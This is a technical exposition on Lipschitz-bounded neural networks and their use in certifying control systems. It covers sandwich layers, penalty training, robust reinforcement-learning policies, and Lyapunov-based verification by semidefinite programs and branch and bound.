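LipSDP certifies network A with a bound of 1, so training that enforces LipSDP's matrix condition on the whole network would allow ReLU networks to compute |x|. Pauli and colleagues trained networks this way in 2020, using an algorithm that alternates between fitting the data and restoring the condition. Wang and Manchester report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) that the extra computation becomes a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

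Wang and Manchester remove the constraint with a change of variables. A matrix of the form $PP^\top$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so they build LipSDP's matrix as such a product and read off the network's weights from it. The result is what they call a sandwich layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top \Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}} + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I.$$

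Here σ is the activation function, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, and A and B come from a version of the Cayley transform. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for all values of the free parameters, so ordinary training algorithms can adjust them. The construction can also produce every network that LipSDP certifies at the chosen limit.

Network A is an example. Let Ψ be the identity, let B be the column $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, and let every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix A be ½. Then $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$. The neurons receive x and −x, and the layer outputs $(|x|, |x|)/\sqrt2$, which has length |x|. Output weights of $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ turn this vector into |x|, with a certified bound of 1.

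Completeness refers to what LipSDP can certify, not to the true constant. For example, the function x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes it for all inputs has a LipSDP bound above 1. The neurons active at large positive inputs must contribute a total slope of 1, and so must those active at large negative inputs. The slope would therefore be 2 if every neuron were active at once, and LipSDP's bound covers that case. This matters little for a controller with a limited range of states, because ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x whenever x is above −10, and its LipSDP bound is 1.

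Wang and Manchester tested how much of the limit each type of layer can use by fitting networks to a square wave. The wave has jumps, so a good fit should be as steep as the limit allows. The table gives the steepest slope found as a share of the limit:

| Layer type | Limit 1 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

For the sandwich network with a limit of 1, the product of the layer norms was 65.9. The true constant lies between 0.999 and 1, so the product bound is about 66 times too high.

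### Training with a penalty

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* argues that the right activation function and training method can make the product bound competitive. Its activation function maps each neuron input z to two outputs, cos z and sin z. Their slopes, −sin z and cos z, always form a vector of length 1, so this activation, like sorting, never shortens a gradient.

It also makes biases unnecessary, which removes one cause of looseness. The sum sin x + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, but a method that ignores biases has to allow for a slope of 2. Any sum of shifted sines can be written as a cos x + b sin x. Here a and b are both zero, so one can tell from the weights alone that the function is constant.

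Training minimises the ordinary loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, the algorithm multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the limit, so μ rises while the bound is above the limit and falls once it is below. The experiments used handwritten digits and ten limits between 10 and 100. The method had the lowest training loss at seven of the limits, and at a limit of 100 the loss with sandwich layers was 2.5 times as high. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the lower loss made little practical difference.

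The results were clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1, the new method's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear technique. The other Lipschitz-limited networks at best roughly matched principal component analysis.

A penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished network meets the limit. One of the ten classifiers ended with a bound 0.23% above the limit, so an engineer would have to check the final network and train it further if necessary. The paper includes no control tasks.

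It also gives a quick way to lower the product bound of an existing network. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged but can change the product bound. For one digit classifier, a search over such rescalings lowered the bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) improve a network with one hidden layer after ordinary training. They minimise the squared error plus a penalty on ρ, the square of LipSDP's bound. This problem isn't convex over all the weights, but it becomes convex if they fix the output weights, LipSDP's multipliers, and which neurons are on for each training example. The algorithm alternates between finding the best hidden weights under these restrictions and updating the multipliers.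 The original network satisfies the restrictions, so the result can't have a higher objective value.

On five regression tasks with 100 hidden neurons, this lowered the objective by an average of 4% to 7% compared with the algorithm of Pauli and colleagues. The result depends heavily on the starting network. When Yin and Lesage-Landry used the on/off states of a random half of its neurons, the objective was worse on every task and roughly doubled on two. Extending the method to deep networks is future work.

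### Control policies with a built-in limit

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested built-in limits on the steepness of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Their first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The best controller for this task switches abruptly between turning one way and the other, which a limit on steepness restricts. Even so, a network of sandwich layers with a limit of 4 scored −157, close to the −153 of an unconstrained network.

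The limited controller kept the pendulum upright when measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds, and also when they contained deliberately chosen errors of length 0.11. The unconstrained controller failed in both cases. With a limit of 4, an error of that length can change the command by at most 0.44, less than half the maximum torque of 1. A stricter limit of 3 harmed performance.

The second task was the video game Pong, where the network sees only the screen and the best possible score is 21. The last column shows how large a change to the image, in Euclidean length, an attacker needed on average to make the network lose:

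| Network | Limit | Steepest slope found | Score | Attack size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | already losing |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

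With a limit of 10, the sandwich network lost less than one point and withstood attacks at least ten times as large. Spectral normalisation never produced a winning network at limits of 20 or below. At a limit of 100, all three limited networks had similar slopes, but the spectrally normalised one scored lower and was easier to beat. The newer layers therefore have advantages beyond a tight bound. Barbara and colleagues attribute the sandwich network's results at strict limits to the wider range of functions it can represent.

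These experiments measure robustness against particular attacks and don't prove that any control loop is stable. The built-in limit bounds how much the command can change for a given change in input, but a stability proof must also show that the physical system stays stable under a controller with that limit.

A Lipschitz bound on the network may also not hold for the whole controller. *APECS* (2025) passes the output of a Lipschitz-bounded network through further nonlinear functions, so it needs a separate bound for the complete control system. For instance, if g has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and values between −1 and 1, the controller x·g(x) can have a constant of up to 2 for x between −1 and 1.

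### Putting the neurons into the Lyapunov inequality

A Lipschitz constant discards the sign of the controller's slope and any detail about where the slope is steep. Sometimes the proof needs exactly this information. Consider the loop

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 0.4\tanh(x_k).$$

The Lipschitz constant of tanh is exactly 1, so the small-gain factor is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the proof fails because this is above 1. Yet every trajectory that starts between −1.915 and 1.915 converges to zero.

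A direct proof uses the neuron's behaviour on a limited range. Write h for tanh(x). For x between −1 and 1, h lies between 0.76x and x, which means that

$$(h - 0.76x)(x - h) \ge 0.$$

Take $V(x) = x^2$ as the Lyapunov function. The amount by which V falls in one step is

$$x^2 - (1.2x - 0.4h)^2 = (h-0.76x)(x-h) + \left(0.32x^2 - 0.8xh + 0.84h^2\right).$$

The first term on the right is never negative on this range, and the second is positive unless x and h are both zero. So V falls at every step, and the states from −1 to 1 belong to the region of attraction. On a wider range from −r to r, 0.76 becomes tanh(r)/r, and the same kind of proof works as long as this is above 0.5. This condition holds for r < 1.915, which is the exact limit.

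For larger systems, a solver searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ and a multiplier for each neuron. The fall in $V$ has to be at least the sum of the neuron terms, weighted by their multipliers. If the network is fixed and the system's dynamics are linear, $P$ and the multipliers enter linearly, so the search is a semidefinite program. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2021) developed this approach for networks with several layers. It resembles LipSDP but only compares each state with the equilibrium, while LipSDP has to cover every pair of states.

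The certified level set must also be small enough to keep every neuron's input within its assumed range. If the system's dynamics are nonlinear, the certificate needs further inequalities to bound the nonlinear part.

The number of neurons limits this approach more than the number of state variables does. The closely related full program that Wang, Seiler and colleagues tested ran out of memory at 100 layers of 50 neurons each.

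### Checking a learned Lyapunov function

A neural network can also serve as the Lyapunov function, which allows regions of almost any shape instead of only ellipsoids. Training uses sampled states and can leave violations between them, so a separate program has to check the whole region. If the program finds a state where the Lyapunov function doesn't decrease, another round of training can include that state.

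One can check the loop above by cutting the region into intervals. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the next state is at most 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 tanh(0.5) = 0.535, so the next value of V is at most 0.286. The current value could be as low as 0.25, so the check is inconclusive. If we split the interval at 0.55, the next value is at most 0.226 on the left half, where V is at least 0.25, and at most 0.270 on the right half, where V is at least 0.3025. V therefore falls throughout the original interval, and the proof does not use a Lipschitz constant.

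Researchers have automated such checks in three main ways:

- Logical solvers, which Chang and colleagues used in 2019, search for a state that violates the conditions and prove that there is none if the search fails. They accept general nonlinear physics. The solver dReal, for example, works with ranges of values much as in the calculation above.
- Mixed-integer programs, used by Wu and colleagues in 2023, give each ReLU an on/off variable. They suit networks made of linear pieces, and the equations of the physics have to fit the same format.
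- Bound propagation, used by Yang and colleagues in 2024, passes guaranteed ranges through the controller, the physics and the Lyapunov function together. It can process many regions at once on graphics processors.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (July 2026) notes that logical solvers scale poorly. Several of the studies it cites on these solvers used networks with only two layers. The paper adds that most earlier work assumed exact physics and no disturbances.

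### Combining the two routes

The July 2026 paper builds a Lipschitz limit into both the controller and the Lyapunov function, then verifies the loop by branch and bound. The limit on the Lyapunov function restricts little in principle, because multiplying a valid Lyapunov function by any positive number gives another valid one. Rescaling a controller changes its commands, so the paper suggests a larger limit for the controller.

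The limits speed up the verification. Let Φ be a quantity that must not be negative, such as the rate at which V falls minus the required rate. For a box with centre m and half-widths v, a Lipschitz constant K for Φ gives

$$\Phi \ge \Phi(m) - K\|v\|.$$

The paper also uses a bound H on the curvature of Φ, meaning how fast its gradient can change:

$$\Phi \ge \Phi(m) - |\nabla\Phi(m)|\,v - \tfrac12 H\|v\|^2.$$

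The uncertainty about the lowest value of Φ in the box is at most K‖v‖ with the first method and H‖v‖² with the second. If K and H are both 10 and the uncertainty must be at most 0.1, ‖v‖ can be 0.01 with the first method and 0.1 with the second. The second method's boxes can therefore be ten times as wide along each axis, so with six state variables it needs a millionth as many.

Curvature bounds are easy to compute for networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant. With three hidden layers of tanh neurons, orthogonal weights and a limit of 1, the curvature is at most 3 × 0.77, or about 2.3. In the paper's comparison, the bound for unconstrained networks grew much faster with depth. The method doesn't suit a Lyapunov function built from a ReLU network, because the network's slope jumps at each kink, but the controller can still use ReLUs.

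The tests covered six simulated systems, including a pendulum with two state variables, a pole on a cart with four, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which normally has six. The worst-case amount of computation still rises steeply with the number of state variables. For K = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 on a cube with sides of length 2, the paper's formula for the first method gives about 80,000 boxes with two state variables and 10¹⁶ with six. Curvature bounds reduce these numbers but don't remove the exponential growth.

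The algorithm can report success when Φ is negative by up to the tolerance, so the required rate of fall has to exceed the tolerance. With a persistent disturbance such as wind, the proof shows only that the state enters a small set around the equilibrium and stays there.

### Where a constant is still needed

Direct verification proves something about a model, so the proof has to allow for the model's errors. The July 2026 paper treats the error as a disturbance. If the model is exact at the equilibrium, the error elsewhere is at most

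$$(K_x + K_u\gamma)\,\|x\|,$$

where $K_x$ and $K_u$ limit how fast the error can change with the state and with the command, and γ is the controller's Lipschitz bound. With $K_x$ = 0.1, $K_u$ = 0.05 and γ = 10, the Lyapunov function has to tolerate an error of 0.6 times the size of the state. If γ were 100, the figure would be 5.1. A built-in limit supplies γ without any estimation, but someone still has to establish $K_x$ and $K_u$.

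If the physics is known only from samples, a bound has to cover the gaps between them. Zhou and colleagues used two Lipschitz constants for this, one for the learned model and one for the real system. Building a limit on the constant into the learned model would remove the need to estimate it, but engineers can't build such a limit into the real system.

A constant is also useful when the controller keeps changing. A direct proof has to be repeated after each update to the weights, but a small-gain proof with a built-in limit on the constant remains valid as long as π(0) stays at zero, so the controller can keep learning while it operates. The same limit also works for any other system that tolerates a controller with that Lipschitz constant.

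The hardness results also apply to direct verification. Suppose the next state equals the command, and the controller sets every entry of the command to a million times F, the spike network from the previous section. If the graph has no clique, F is zero and every state goes straight to the equilibrium; otherwise, at least one state in the box jumps far outside it. A fast verifier that gave the right answer for every such loop could therefore detect cliques quickly, which is impossible unless P equals NP. A built-in limit avoids the problem by ruling out spikes that steep.
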